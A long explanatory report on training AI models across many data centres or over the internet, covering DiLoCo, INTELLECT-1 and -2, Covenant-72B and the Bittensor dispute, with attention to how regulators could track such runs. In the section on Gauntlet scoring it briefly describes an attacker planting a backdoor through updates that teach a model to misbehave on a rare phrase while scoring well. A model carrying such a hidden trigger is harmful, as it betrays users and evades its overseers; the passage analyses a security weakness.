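Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50. Site A processes 200 examples and gets a gradient of 0.4 for it, while site B processes 100 examples and gets 0.1. The weighted average is:

(200 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1) ÷ 300 = 0.3

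If the developer sets the step size to 0.1, both sites subtract 0.1 × 0.3 and arrive at 0.47. A single site that processed all 300 examples would reach the same number. So splitting the work this way does not make the model worse, apart from rounding, but it does take longer.

The gradient that the sites exchange has one value for each of the model's parameters, however much data each site has processed. A bigger model therefore needs faster links between sites, though the sites can compute for longer between exchanges if they use bigger batches.

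### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have done

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres. Google divided the model among the chips within each "superpod", a large group of its own TPU chips, which requires very fast connections. Between superpods it used data parallelism. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later family of models that Google also trained across several data centres, using pods of 8,960 chips and synchronising at every step.

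Google has not said how far apart these data centres were. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on one campus in Ohio, and drew between 20 and 200 MW. If so, the run doesn't show that Google can coordinate training across distant regions. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the run achieved 93% "goodput", a measure of effective training progress. Gemini 1.0 achieved 97% at a smaller scale. Chips failed several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run, so distance alone can't explain the lost 7%.

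Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's launch video for GPT-4.5 as evidence that the company trained the model in several data centres, but the distances between them are not public. The clearest long-distance example is a test in which, according to Epoch AI, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater campus near Atlanta to another in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason for building so far apart. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other purposes.

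The two campuses were barely operating as a pair at the time. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* says that the Mount Pleasant campus began operating in April 2026, and estimates that its computing equipment has 369 MW of power. Atlanta has had four buildings running since June, with 636 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Together the two campuses have slightly less power than Amazon's single campus at New Carlisle.

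Neither of Microsoft's announcements names a model trained at both campuses. A Microsoft manager describes the network as several sites supporting "one job", but the company's *Infinite scale* (2025) also presents it as a way to assign different kinds of work to whichever chips are free. A fast link between two campuses is therefore weak evidence that they are training a model together.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

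Epoch AI has calculated whether data parallelism could work on a much larger scale, using a hypothetical network of 23 data centres joined by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Each data centre would sit beside a gas plant in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. The researchers did not test the network experimentally, and they doubt that these particular plants would all be available.

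The sites would hold about 3.7 million of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

How often the sites must synchronise depends on the batch size. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain point the extra accuracy hardly helps. Epoch AI puts that point at 1.1 billion tokens for this run:

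2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

The researchers wanted each exchange to take no more than about 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second. Part of this is signal delay. A signal travelling at 200 km per millisecond takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, and the switches at 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond.

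Sending the data takes longer. With 16 bits for each parameter, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Each site would pass pieces of it to its neighbours in both directions, and they would add their own numbers and pass the result on until every site had the total. With this method, each link carries about one full gradient each way per update. At 6 petabits per second, that gives:

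1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

Over 1.8 million updates, the exchanges would add about four and a half days to the 100-day run. The delay could be shorter, because a site can send the first parts of its gradient while it calculates the rest.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. On an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, a single exchange of gradients would take 32 hours and the whole training run more than 6,000 years. Training over the public internet therefore requires methods that synchronise much less often. Today's models need far less bandwidth. Two sites training a model with 2 trillion parameters could exchange gradients in about 0.16 seconds over a link with MAREA's capacity.

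Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the computers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the total cost.

That cost estimate looks too low because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, or 345,000 transceivers around the ring. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. Even then, the network would cost less than 5% as much as the buildings.

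The batch size matters more. Nobody has trained with batches of 1.1 billion tokens on a dataset this large, and the figure comes from extending a trend seen in much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. Smaller batches would mean more exchanges, each as long as before:

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Computing time per batch | Days added to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
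| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 4.5 |
| 550 million | 3.6 million | 2.4 seconds | 9 |
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 79 |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, since the same trend implies that longer runs can use larger batches. A company could also buy more bandwidth or overlap more of the communication with computing. But the claim that the penalty for distance is only 5% holds only if very large batches work about as well as expected.

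The calculation is conservative in other respects. It assumes that all the computing goes into pretraining, but developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, most chips generate attempts at tasks (inference), and a smaller group uses the results to update the model. The two groups can be in different places. In one experiment in *TensorHub* (2026), chips in a second data centre each waited 7.8 seconds for updated parameters. When one copy of the model fetched the parameters over the long link and passed them to other copies nearby, it waited 2.5 seconds and the others waited 0.45 seconds.

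### Why companies still build giant campuses

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one big site wherever they can get the power. Every long-distance link is another thing that can break, and engineers have to write more complicated software to schedule the work and save the model's progress. A company that spreads training across sites also needs permits and skilled workers in many places, and permission to lay fibre across state lines. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as future methods that might need too much communication to work across them.

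Construction in 2026 fits this prediction. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Clusters that span several campuses remain uncommon, and companies have demonstrated them only at smaller scales than the largest sites. The five biggest planned campuses in Epoch AI's ranking would each have 1.5 to 2.3 GW for computing equipment by 2028. The largest is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is being built by the company with the most publicised multi-campus network.

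The schedule may slip. Epoch AI expected the second Wisconsin building to open in February 2027, but *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reports that it will not be complete until 2028.

Companies also have little reason to combine campuses to train present models. At 35% of peak 8-bit speed, Fairwater Atlanta alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less computation than that. Linking sites will matter much more if developers attempt runs hundreds of times larger. No planned campus could supply the 10 GW in Epoch AI's example by itself.

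### One company, many permits

A company that trains a model at 23 sites controls the training as fully as it would at one site. It chooses the data, writes the code, owns or rents the chips and decides who may use the finished model. A government that wants to intervene therefore needs to deal with only one company.

The sites would also be easy to see. The smallest in Epoch AI's example has about 300 MW, and satellite searches become unreliable only below about 100 MW. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that governments could track such training runs because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a leading model. They add that using smaller sites would require large fibre-laying projects, which are hard to hide.

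They are right about ownership, but the fibre reveals less than they suggest. Microsoft reused cables it already owned, and Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States has vast amounts of unused fibre in the ground, so linking sites may not require new cable. Officials could know about every building and still not know which ones were training the same model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a site that only generates a model's attempts at training tasks would look to an inspector like one that answers customers' questions.

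A power limit on each site would do little to restrain such a company. If the limit were 500 MW, six of the 23 sites would have to shrink, and the company could recover the lost 625 MW by building two more. A 500 MW limit on the combined power of all the sites used to train one model would cut the training run to a twentieth of its size.

If the law limited each site to 20 MW, the figure in the data centre moratorium bill, and did not count linked sites together, the company would need 500 sites. Each would have about 100 racks of chips, and their network ports could not carry 6 petabits per second. On Epoch AI's method, each exchange would take about 0.8 seconds, and the run would last about 17 days longer. Finding 500 sites and getting permits for them would probably be a bigger obstacle than the delay. But if the company managed it, officials could easily miss the sites, which would be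 less conspicuous than the 23 campuses they replaced.

Local permits do little to limit a training run spread across several towns, because each town decides only on its own sites. Casey reports that in October Mount Pleasant's planners approved Microsoft's revised design, which has seven new buildings instead of nine but more floor space overall. The village expects the property tax to far exceed the cost of services. One member of the commission asked for protection against noise, which residents had sued Microsoft over in July. These are reasonable concerns for a village, but its officials have no say over the Atlanta site, or over another data centre Microsoft plans in Kenosha, eight miles away. If one town refused a permit for a 300 MW site, a 10 GW run would lose 3% of its power, and the company could look for another town.

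## INTELLECT-1: training over the ordinary internet

A group without its own fibre has to synchronise its machines over the public internet. In autumn 2024 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 this way, on machines that 30 companies and individuals supplied from three continents. The startup used DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind.

### A slow connection

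Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. In ordinary data parallelism, every machine shares one number per parameter at every step. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, so at 32 bits each, sending one update would take:

10^10 × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) ≈ 5,300 seconds, or 89 minutes

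Sending an update at 8 bits per parameter would take 22 minutes. Even that is far too slow to do after every step, because a server with eight H100s could compute each step in about 23 seconds. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 93,000 steps, so sending a 32-bit update after each one would have taken nearly 16 years, and an 8-bit update about four. In the usual ring exchange these times roughly double, because each machine also passes on other machines' numbers.

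### DiLoCo step by step

The simplest remedy is to synchronise less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method for doing this whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each round of training goes as follows:

1. All k workers (a worker may be one server or a whole data centre) start with the same parameters, θₜ₋₁, where t is the number of the round.
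2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard training method that adapts the size of each adjustment to the parameter. Worker i ends up with parameters wᵢ.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δᵢ = θₜ₋₁ − wᵢ
4. The workers average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model, and every worker receives the result, θₜ.

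The outer update uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running memory, v, of the direction in which earlier rounds moved each parameter:

vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + Δ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η(Δ + μvₜ)

Here μ sets how much of the old memory survives each round, and η is the size of the outer step.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and after H steps one worker has moved it to 0.44 and another to 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so simply averaging the two copies would give 0.46. If μ is 0.9, η is 0.4 and the memory from earlier rounds is 0.05, the new memory is 0.085 and the parameter moves to 0.453, slightly further in the direction it was already going than simple averaging would take it. The momentum matters a good deal in practice, and Douillard and colleagues got poor results without it.

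Data parallelism gives the same result as training at a single site, but DiLoCo does not, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. This drift did surprisingly little harm. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same computation and 500 times as much communication. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model had 400 million parameters, so the experiments did not show whether the method would work at a useful size.

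### Sending fewer bits

Workers can also shrink each update. One way is quantisation, which rounds every number to one of a fixed set of values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. Another is sparsification, in which a worker sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

Both methods lose information, and the errors can accumulate over thousands of rounds. Error feedback limits the damage by having each worker store the difference between what it calculated and what it sent, then add that difference to its next update. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.25 and a worker wants to send 0.37 in one round and 0.30 in the next. Without error feedback, it sends 0.25 twice, a total of 0.50 instead of 0.67. With error feedback, it sends 0.25, adds the missing 0.12 to 0.30 to get 0.42, and sends 0.50. The total is then 0.75, which is closer to 0.67, and the worker subtracts the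 excess 0.08 from its next update. With sparsification, the small changes that a worker leaves out build up in the same way until they are large enough to send.

DiLoCo still needs a fast link for short periods, because every worker sends its whole update at once and then waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, the first might synchronise at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Workers keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the shared version into their own. They also send only 4 bits per parameter.

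Together these changes cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters, data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5. An ordinary data centre can provide that, but it is still at least 16 times the speed of the home connection above.

### Machines that fail or fall behind

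In both versions of DiLoCo, every worker must finish its steps before the shared model can be updated. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central "syncer". Once a minimum number of learners have reported, which can be as low as one, the syncer waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, then combines whatever has arrived. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data and leaves out any that have crashed until they return.

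The Google researchers tested this by simulating failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system that size has a failure about every 26 seconds. The system spent 58% of its time on useful work when it used data parallelism that could drop broken chips and carry on, and 88% when it used eight decoupled learners. The two methods produced 5-billion-parameter models that scored about the same on tests of text and images. However, the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

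Mixed hardware also causes less trouble. When the researchers combined two types of Google's TPU chips, the slowest learners lagged the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added random delays. Waiting for every learner wasted 16% of the available time, while not waiting at all wasted none but produced a clearly worse model. The brief extra wait kept the chips fully used and produced a model about as good as the one from the fully synchronised run.

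A company could use this method to borrow chips that are idle at night. In one test, the researchers quadrupled the number of learners for part of the run, which cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism. Inspectors might therefore find that the sites taking part in a run change from one day to the next. The syncer, which keeps the master copy of the model, runs on ordinary processors, so a register of AI chips like the one in the draft treaty would probably not include it.

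### What Prime Intellect did in 2024

INTELLECT-1 used the original DiLoCo with 8-bit updates. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, say the run lasted 42 days and covered 1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that makes:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

INTELLECT-1 used about an eight-thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4. That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but above the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would require approval and monitoring. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting H100s for that much computation would cost less than $100,000. Prime Intellect could have trained the model in one data centre, but distributed the training to show that the method worked.

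Each contributed node was a data-centre server with eight H100s, not a home computer, and connections between nodes ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, or 112 H100s, which would draw at most about 140 kW. A single node is half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would register, but the treaty's definition of a cluster would count all the networked nodes as one.

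Each node trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then synchronised. The time this took depended on how far apart the nodes were:

| Location of nodes | Median synchronisation time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 min 43 s | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 6 min 22 s | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7 min 49 s | 83% |

On a 60-megabit home connection, the same exchange would have taken about 44 minutes, longer than the training between exchanges.

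Much of the engineering dealt with unreliable machines and links. Software continually measured the speed between nodes and arranged them in a ring that avoided the slowest connections. Every node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. A new node first had to download the current model, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the others waited. The run survived gradual changes well, but when four of 12 nodes dropped out at the same time, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy.

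The finished model was respectable for its size, though well behind the best of 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues compare it with older models that companies had trained centrally, including two of Meta's first LLaMA models from 2023:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
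| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

INTELLECT-1 falls between the two LLaMA models on two of the tests, as its size would suggest, but comes last on HellaSwag. The models also learned from different text, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to training over long distances. More than half of INTELLECT-1's training data was a collection chosen for its educational value, which probably helped more with exam questions than with everyday situations. Epoch AI estimates that its overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time with similar training compute. That would suggest a fairly small penalty from training over long distances.

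Further training, which used outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, raised the MMLU score to 49.9. Some of the final version's ability therefore comes from a model that Meta trained conventionally.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, appeared in May 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-2*) used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

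Contributors' machines generated attempts at the problems, and the company's own trusted cluster used the results to update the model. This is much easier to spread around the world than pretraining, because contributors never have to exchange updates. Generating text also takes less memory than training, so some contributors could use consumer graphics cards.

Each new version of the model was a 62-gigabyte file that took 14 minutes on average to send out. Contributors kept working with an older version in the meantime. In a trial with a smaller model, attempts from versions up to four steps out of date worked as well as those from the current version. The trusted cluster took about 22 minutes for each step, roughly as long as contributors took to supply the next batch, so it was rarely idle.

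Contributors' machines did about four times as much computation as the trusted cluster. This was partly because the team discarded any problem on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since the model learns only from the difference between good and bad attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues expect contributors to be able to do a larger share of the work as problems get harder and successes rarer.

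Strangers might cheat, for example by using a smaller model to save money. So each machine had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and the company's validators recomputed a random sample to check it. Checking a record this way is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. The software also assigned the problems so that nobody could pick easy ones, and the company could expel contributors who failed a check.

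INTELLECT-2's gains over QwQ-32B were small. The score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and the score on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8, while the ability to follow instructions fell slightly. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests by other researchers in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, although they could not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

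INTELLECT-2 is a better example than INTELLECT-1 of what regulators might miss. The draft treaty's inspectors might slow the links between chips to prevent training, but slower links would hardly affect machines that only download a model and generate text.

### Back to the data centre

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional central cluster in 2025. Epoch AI describes that run as larger than INTELLECT-2 and thinks it prepares for bigger decentralised runs. Other groups have trained larger models over the internet, including Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters.

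The company now makes its money by selling tools and computing power. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that it raised $130 million in July, has more than 6,000 customers and takes in over $100 million a year. In October, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) described one of the company's latest projects, in which more than 2,000 AI agents spent two weeks rewriting its programming assistant. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, through Prime Intellect's inference service. This business is very different from asking volunteers to lend their servers, though the same reinforcement learning tools could support another decentralised run.

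### What it costs to spread a run out

The best evidence on how DiLoCo affects model quality comes from Google. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models of many sizes, using the same amount of data for both methods at each size. It measured loss, the model's average error in predicting text. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo.

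| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using more copies of the model makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo does better than data parallelism once the model is large enough, apparently because the outer update is itself useful.

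These percentages look trivial, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that even 1% is expensive to recover. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. The model would have to be 28% larger to recover the original loss. Since training used 20 tokens of data per parameter, the data would also grow by 28%, and the total computation by about 60%. Epoch AI puts the extra computation at 50%.

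Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one, assuming every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the necessary compute by 1.5. Applying the formula directly gives nearly nine times as much. Both numbers are extrapolations, because the study tested at most eight copies.

The real penalty could be lower, since it shrinks as models grow. Using eight copies instead of one takes nearly twice the compute at 90 million parameters but only about a third more at 2.4 billion. The penalty could also be higher, because the copies in this study synchronised every 30 steps and INTELLECT-1's every 100, and less frequent synchronisation generally raises the loss. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 16 workers to 64 used four times as much computation and data and brought almost no improvement.

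If the sixfold figure is about right, compute thresholds are stricter for distributed runs of this kind than for centralised ones. A model trained on 10,000 nodes with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be only about as good as one trained centrally with 10^25 FLOP.

If bandwidth were the only limit, training runs could be much larger than INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI calculates that 4-bit updates and sparsification could support a model eight times as large, which would take about 64 times as much training compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Continuing to train during exchanges might allow another factor of four, taking the run past the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI wrote in December 2025, nobody had tested all these methods together at that scale.

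Such a model would have about 160 billion parameters, and DiLoCo requires every node to hold all of them. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1,117 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, each contributor would need more than 20 H100s instead of eight. That is more memory than the draft treaty would allow in an unregistered cluster.

### Who was in charge

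Prime Intellect made all the important decisions about INTELLECT-1. It chose the model's design, the training data and the software, changed the data mix towards the end, and carried out the later training with a few partner companies. Contributors supplied machines and could withdraw them. Under the definitions of Kryś and colleagues, the run had many participants, as in decentralised training, but a central organiser, as in distributed training.

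INTELLECT-2 was open to more people than INTELLECT-1, but it depended on Prime Intellect no less. A central program invited each new machine to join and gave it work, and the company's servers sent out the model and checked the results. A government that wanted to stop either run could have ordered the company to switch off those servers.

Recovering the model would have been much harder. Every INTELLECT-1 node held a complete copy during training, and Prime Intellect published the final model, many intermediate versions and the software. The acknowledgements list well-known companies such as Hugging Face and people identified only by online pseudonyms. Any of them with enough hardware could have continued training from the latest copy.

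In 2025 the company described its central coordinator as a weakness and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system in which machines would find one another. An authority would then have no single server to shut down, but it would still know which company designed the model and started the run.

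## Covenant-72B: a training network open to outsiders

Prime Intellect approved every contributor to INTELLECT-1. Covenant AI, another startup, did not require approval when it began training Covenant-72B in September 2025. It used Bittensor, a permissionless network, so anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn cryptocurrency for useful work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019, and its tokens had a total market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

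### A large model on half a megawatt

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text. By the usual formula:

6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Covenant-72B used eight times the training compute of INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and each round used updates from at most 20 of them, with an average of 16.9. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

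NVIDIA gives a maximum of about 14.3 kW for its DGX B200, a server with eight of these chips, so twenty servers would draw up to 286 kW. An average of 24.4 participants were submitting updates at any time, including those whose work the network rejected, which brings the figure to about 350 kW. Cooling and electrical losses might raise it to half a megawatt, and the true figure may be somewhat higher because some participants used more than eight chips. Half a megawatt is a fortieth of the limit in the data centre moratorium bill, and the machines were in many different places.

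Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates using a version of DiLoCo that compresses them 146-fold. At that pace, the 6,190 rounds would take about three months. Lidin and colleagues say each exchange took 70 seconds on average, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are inconsistent, because each update is about 2 gigabytes even after compression, and downloading the other 19 updates would take ten minutes at that speed. The participants probably had faster connections, as data centres with B200s usually do. With 500-megabit connections, they would have spent at least a third of their time waiting.

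The finished model did about as well as older models of similar size that companies had trained in data centres. Lidin and colleagues tested all the models without giving them worked examples first, which is why INTELLECT-1 scores lower in their results than in its own technical report.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
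|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase, in which the team switched to 14 billion tokens of better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that, it scored 62.5, behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, so matching it did not threaten the leading companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) similarly describes Covenant-72B in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

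### How the network scores and pays contributors

An open network will attract people who want the payment without doing the work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Covenant AI's defence, a scoring system called Gauntlet. It relies on validators, who put up tokens as a deposit and judge the other participants' updates. A round goes roughly as follows:

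1. The system assigns each participant some training data. Participants train their copies of the model and upload their updates to cloud storage before a deadline.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many participants. It looks for late or badly formatted updates, and for copies of the model that have drifted too far from the shared one.
3. The validator tests a few randomly chosen updates more thoroughly. It measures the model's loss, L, on a sample of text before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update, βΔ, to the parameters, θ:

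   LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

4. It repeats this test on the data it assigned to that participant. Someone who really trained on that data should improve the model's predictions of it more than its predictions of other text. Someone who copied another participant's update would probably not.
5. The validator combines these results with earlier ones, and the network averages the updates from the highest-ranked participants into the shared model.

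If the model's loss on a sample is 2.500, an update that lowers it to 2.496 scores 0.004, and one that raises it to 2.503 scores −0.003. Raw scores vary widely from round to round, so Gauntlet uses them only to rank participants and keeps a running rating for each, much as chess federations do for players.

Payment rises with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest scorer. If three participants are 3, 2 and 1 points ahead, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, so they receive 64%, 29% and 7% of the tokens. This is meant to make one strong entry earn more than several weak ones, so that people pool their chips instead of registering many times. Each failed quick check multiplies part of a participant's score by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut that part by about two-thirds.

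Gauntlet is better at catching lazy participants than saboteurs. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system might not detect some malicious participants, and that a single bad update could do harm before its sender's rating fell. To limit the damage, the software scales updates so that no single one dominates the average. But an attacker could send updates that improve the model's general predictions while teaching it to misbehave in response to a rare phrase. Those updates would probably score well on a test of average loss. The attacker might also be hard to find, since Bittensor's contributors can be anonymous, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025).

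### What Covenant AI controlled

Contributors could decide whether to take part and how to run their machines, but they had little say over the model. Covenant AI chose the design, the training data and the scoring rules. It changed the training schedule when fewer people than expected took part, and again when progress stalled. After the open run ended, it trained the chat version itself. According to its progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, the company also gave contributors less time per round when they found ways to work faster.

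The network had other central points too. The validator with the largest deposit kept the reference copy of the model and published the list of participants whose updates counted. When that validator crashed, participants could fall out of sync. All the updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. A government could therefore have disrupted the run by approaching Covenant AI, the main validator or Cloudflare, although participants might have moved to another storage company.

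Joining was also expensive. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a 14.3 kW server would cost about $540,000. Renting was more realistic. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so if rents are proportional to speed and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, one server would cost about $80,000 for three months. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the team later found that the token price and the cost of B200s left contributors little room to improve their performance. Entry costs for open runs can be lower. *Agora* (2026) reports that a smaller open run by the startup Pluralis used 330 contributor machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, but its model had only 8.6 billion parameters.

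### The April 2026 split

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the technical report appeared, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading Bittensor's software, but Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he chose.

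Bittensor consists of subnets, separate projects that each receive a share of newly issued tokens. Dare also alleged that Steeves had punished Covenant AI by suspending payments to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied the next day, denying that he could suspend payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He said he had sold some tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because they were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not answer the allegation about the three keyholders, which matters most for deciding whether anyone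 controls the network.

Covenant AI faced accusations of its own. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026) reports that Astrid Intelligence, a London company, said a departing "prominent subnet operator", evidently Covenant AI, had sold a large part of its holdings. TAO, Bittensor's main token, fell 15% within two hours of Dare's announcement. People paid in tokens bear the risk of such falls however well they do their work.

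Neither side could withdraw the model after the dispute, because Covenant AI had published the final weights and many intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The subnet lost the team that had designed and managed the training programme, so the programme did not continue in the same form.

### A trillion parameters, or 8.6 billion

Steeves restarted the subnet as Teutonic within days. "We are going to train 1 Trillion", he wrote, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. He thought Gauntlet, which he had helped design, was too limited because it pushed everyone towards the same hardware.

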